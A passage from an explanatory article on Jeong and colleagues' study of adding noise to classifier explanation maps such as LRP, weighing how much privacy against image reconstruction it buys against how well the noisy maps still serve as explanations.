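How much the noise degrades the explanations is harder to judge. For the last column of the table, Jeong and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its original map and by its noisy map, then compared the classifier's internal representations of the two results. LRP, which leaked the most, also lost the most similarity. On the three other datasets, the similarity scores were between 0.88 and 0.96, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that the noisy maps still largely work as explanations.

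A score of 0.88 may be less impressive than it sounds, however. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from predictions alone scored 0.83 on the same type of measure, although they had little structural similarity to the originals (0.17 on a scale where 1 is identical). Jeong and colleagues' comparison also doesn't establish whether the noisy maps remain faithful, which a deletion test could help check.

An operator can reduce the noise to raise the similarity score, but this weakens privacy. On the celebrity photographs, lowering the noise's average squared size from 0.0040 to 0.0005 raised the score from 0.63 to 0.85. A project that uses explanation-guided learning can avoid part of this trade-off by training on the original maps and adding noise only to the maps it releases.

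The noise doesn't stop an attacker who can build a good copy of the classifier and compute explanations from that copy. Jeong and colleagues treat this as a separate threat that requires a defence against copying the model.
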